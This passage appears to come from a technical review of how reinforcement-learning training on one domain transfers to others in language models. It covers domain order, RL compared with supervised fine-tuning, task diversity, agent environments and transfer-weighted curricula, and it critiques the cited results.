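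The researchers think a model learns from games to work within constraints, which also helps in algebra. But the model hardly learned to play. In a separate test, training on several games raised the score on a held-out game from 0 to only 3.3. The 22-point improvement in algebra may instead come from learning something more general, such as writing out its working or following the answer format. Training on games with random rewards, or rewarding only the format, would help distinguish these explanations.

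The gains also depended on the model. After training on the library's mathematics categories, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved by 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by 1.1. Many of the experiments in this section use Qwen models, so transfer may be smaller in other models.

### The order of domains

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on one domain after another. Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly better than separate models trained on each. The reverse order gave 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science. Forgetting could explain the lower science score, because science came first, but not the lower mathematics score, because the model was trained on mathematics last.

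They also tried all six orders of three domains, and compared them with training on a shuffled mixture. These are the best and worst orders for mathematics, science and logic:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
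| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

(These scores come from a separate evaluation and are not comparable with the earlier gains. The paper gives 70.0 for the average in the second row, but the three scores average 69.3.)

Every training order that put mathematics before science beat every order that put science first, and the same was true when puzzles replaced logic. The mixture had the highest average in both sets, though with puzzles it beat the best order by only 0.6 points. It also beat the separate models in science, logic and puzzles but scored 2 to 3 points lower in mathematics. Mathematics had gained the most from training on other domains in the first experiment, so a domain that gains a lot from others may stop gaining from them once it is trained directly.

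The main practical result is that the order of training on a fixed set of domains can greatly change the outcome. The best and worst orders differed by 13 points, while the mixture and the separate models differed by only 2. Because every order used the same three datasets, neither the number of domains nor their similarity can explain the 13-point gap. Yang and colleagues say they do not know what causes it.

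### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, seems to do more harm outside the trained domain than reinforcement learning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared the two methods on tasks that a model completes in a single reply. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) reports that, in this comparison, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's performance in other domains.

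*Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. (A different Li team ran the study of mathematics, code and puzzles.) The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on ten optimisation tasks, such as finding a short route through a list of cities or packing valuable items into a limited space. The reward depended on whether a solution was valid, which a program can easily check, and on how close it came to a good reference solution. They then tested the model on five unrelated benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, science and instruction following.

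| Training | Valid solutions to the optimisation tasks | Average on the five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 50.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 38.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.1% | 53.6 |

The researchers think the gap arises because fine-tuning makes the model copy particular solutions, while reinforcement learning makes it explore and learn from its mistakes. However, the two runs differed in other ways. The worked solutions came from a much larger model, so the smaller one had to imitate an unfamiliar style, and fine-tuning used a learning rate 25 times higher. The fine-tuned model also scored 18.7 on GPQA, below the 25 expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a proper answer. The result is a good reason to be careful with this kind of fine-tuning, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the choice of method.

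### Is diversity worth more than quantity?

*Forge* also includes the claim that "task diversity drives generalization more than data quantity". The evidence is a comparison of models trained on different numbers of the optimisation tasks:

| Tasks in training | Average on the five other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

The difference between 3 tasks and 10 is 0.6 points, which is too small to support the claim. The paper reports only one run for each number of tasks, and the score did not rise between 3 and 5. Nearly all of the 0.6 points came from two benchmarks, while the score fell slightly on one of the others and did not change on another. The paper's text also reports a 3.8-point gain in mathematics for 7 tasks over 3, but in its table, 3.8 points is the gain over the untrained model, and the gain over the model trained on 3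 tasks is only 1.4.

Training on a single task could produce most of the benefit. In another experiment, training on the route-finding task alone gave averages between 51.5 and 52.9, depending on the mix of easy and hard problems and their order. The highest of these averages was 2.5 points above the untrained model's, compared with a gain of 3.2 points from training on ten tasks. Changing the difficulty of the route-finding problems had a larger effect than going from 3 tasks to 10.

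The experiment could not compare the effect of diversity with that of quantity, because the researchers did not vary the total number of examples while keeping the tasks the same. The 10-task mixture had about a third as many examples per task, so the total stayed roughly constant. Spreading that total over ten tasks did not harm other abilities and may have helped them a little.

A study of programming provides better evidence, because it varied both. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, first trained Qwen3-8B Base on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Performance levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set brought little benefit. They then had a larger model write new problems of four kinds:

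- Write a program that fits a description and some examples of inputs and outputs.
- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Given a program and a test, find a valid input that makes the test fail.

Running the program produces the correct answer or checks the model's, so nobody has to label anything, much as in Chen and colleagues' self-supervised tasks.

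The researchers trained two models on 20,000 problems each, one using only the first kind and the other using 5,000 of each kind. The second model did better on two mathematics benchmarks, neither of which closely resembles its training data. On new programming problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The first model improved on easy problems but got worse at medium-difficulty ones, a decline the second model avoided.

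When Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 problems of the first kind to the 25,000 real ones, Qwen3-8B improved at programming, but its mathematics scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. The varied mixture had a quarter as many problems of the first kind and did better in mathematics. This gain is the informative result for a fixed budget, because adding more problems of the first kind had not produced it.

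The result still does not separate the effect of diversity from that of similarity. Predicting a program's output requires working through a calculation step by step, so it is arguably closer to solving a mathematics problem than writing a program is. All of the gain could have come from that one task. Training separate models on 20,000 problems of each kind would settle this, because the mixture could then be compared with the best single task and not just the first one.

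Training on the 20,000 varied problems also gave both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B better mathematics scores than training on the 25,000 real ones, and both models solved more problems within ten attempts. This is a reasonable argument for generating varied problems instead of collecting more real ones. It is weaker evidence about diversity than the other comparison, because the two sets also differ in source, wording and probably difficulty. Difficulty matters a lot. When the training set was 3,036 synthetic problems of a single difficulty, medium problems led to better results on harder tests than easy ones did, while very hard problems slowed learning because the model rarely earned a reward.

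### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by searching a website, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Each environment has its own commands and way of describing what the agent sees, so a skill may not transfer between two environments even when they call for similar reasoning.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, household chores described in text, and a simple grid world. In the environment used for training, success rates rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. In the other four, they rose by 3.3 and 3.4 points.

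These averages are small, but some individual effects were large gains and others large losses. Training on search questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shop score from 28.6 to 47.1, which makes sense because both tasks require good search terms. Training in the shop raised the search score by only 2.1 points. It raised the grid-world score by 12.2 points, but training in the grid world cut the shop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

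Xi and colleagues attribute that loss to the grid world's list of available actions, which appears at every step. An agent that learns to rely on the list struggles when there isn't one. This explanation is incomplete, because in their own results the same grid-world training raised the smaller model's shop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The effect of this training must depend on what the model could already do.

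Liu and colleagues examined more closely which training environments do the least harm to performance in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: the shop and household chores from the other study, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box through a grid), and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). Before the main training, they fine-tuned the model on examples from every environment except Sokoban. For each environment, the table shows the average length of the text describing each situation, the average number of steps (counting failures as 50), and the average drop in success rate in the other three environments.

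| Trained in | Length of description (characters) | Steps | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| Online shop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| Household chores | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Training on environments with long descriptions and long tasks best preserved performance in other environments. Similarity between the training and test tasks predicted this poorly. Household chores and the laboratory work in SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, but training on chores lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, while training on the puzzle game Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0.

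With just four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. They therefore tested one of the two properties directly. In about half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task. In all six comparisons, this raised the average success rate in the other environments, by 1.2 to 5.3 points. (These figures come from the paper's success rates, because some of its percentage changes do not match them.)

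The test shows that the content of the descriptions matters, though perhaps for a different reason than their length. Random details also make each situation look a little different, so the agent cannot rely on exact wording. This resembles the string-rewriting experiments, where more varied inputs partly made up for having fewer rules. Even with the added details, 14 of the 15 scores in other environments were still lower than before training.

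The two studies disagree on whether training in one environment usually helps or hurts performance in others, perhaps because their models had different prior training. Xi and colleagues began with general-purpose models that had little practice as agents, so almost any environment could teach them the basics. The Llama models had already had some training in several of the test environments, so they had more skill to lose. Liu and colleagues found that this earlier training also affected what the models forgot. After reinforcement learning in the shop, the model fine-tuned on the three environments other than Sokoban fell from 14.1 to 9.0 on Sokoban, while a model without that fine-tuning stayed at about 12.5. The fine-tuned model lost less in the environments its fine-tuning had covered.

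Adding a second training environment had mixed effects on unseen ones. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in the shop and then in one of three other environments, its score in the crafting game rose by 10 to 16 points, compared with 7 after training in the shop alone. But training in the grid world after the crafting game lowered the shop score from 38.3 to 23.0, below the untrained model's score. Order mattered here too. The model scored 15.6 points higher in the crafting game when it trained in the grid world before the search questions than in the opposite order.

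A model trained in the five environments one after another did about as well in them as a model trained on a shuffled mixture of all five, with some forgetting of chores and search. Mixing is a convenient way to get one agent that works in several known environments, but this comparison gives no evidence that it would help in a new one, because the models were tested only in the five used for training.

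### Weighting domains by estimated transfer

If domains differ so much in how much they help others, a developer might do better by choosing their proportions during training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the Yang team that studied the order of domains, did this in *Transferability for General Reasoning* with mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science. Training on each domain separately had again shown uneven transfer. With the same budget, training on tables improved simulation by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics improved it by 5.0.

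Their program picks one domain for each training step, favouring those with a high score:

score = β × learnability + (1 − β) × transferability

Learnability is the average absolute value of the advantages. It is high when the model's attempts at the same problem include both successes and failures, and zero when all attempts at each problem get the same reward. Transferability is an estimate of how much a training step in one domain helps the others. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between learnability and transferability.

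The estimate uses the gradients from each domain. For a small training step of size η on domain A, the effect on domain B is roughly:

change in loss on B ≈ −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step on A lowers the loss on both domains, but if they point in opposite directions, the step raises the loss on B. The program updates each domain's average cosine similarity with all the others throughout training. This adds less than 1% to the training time, because training already calculates the gradients.

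The method raised average accuracy across 14 benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.8 points compared with sampling domains in proportion to their size, a hand-designed schedule, and a version that used learnability alone. It came first on both models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Performance dropped sharply without the transferability term, so the gain did not come only from picking problems of suitable difficulty. The method also gave mathematics less weight, because gradients from mathematics were less aligned with those from the other domains. Developers who train mostly on mathematics may therefore be using one of the less useful domains for general reasoning.

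The curriculum's success is a little surprising, since gradient similarity had barely predicted the results of joint training in the fine-tuning experiment on 38 instruction tasks. Cosine similarity also cannot capture asymmetric transfer. But the curriculum needs only each domain's average similarity to the others, and can correct that average as the model changes. These averages could be misleading for a developer with a single target, and it would be safer to measure accuracy on the target directly, as Siboni and Rostami did.

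Yang and colleagues also found that training on a random mix of all six domains beat training on any single domain, whichever domain was tested. This supports using broad mixtures to train general reasoning, but the mix always included the tested domain. Leaving each domain out of training in turn would show how well training on the other five transfers to it.
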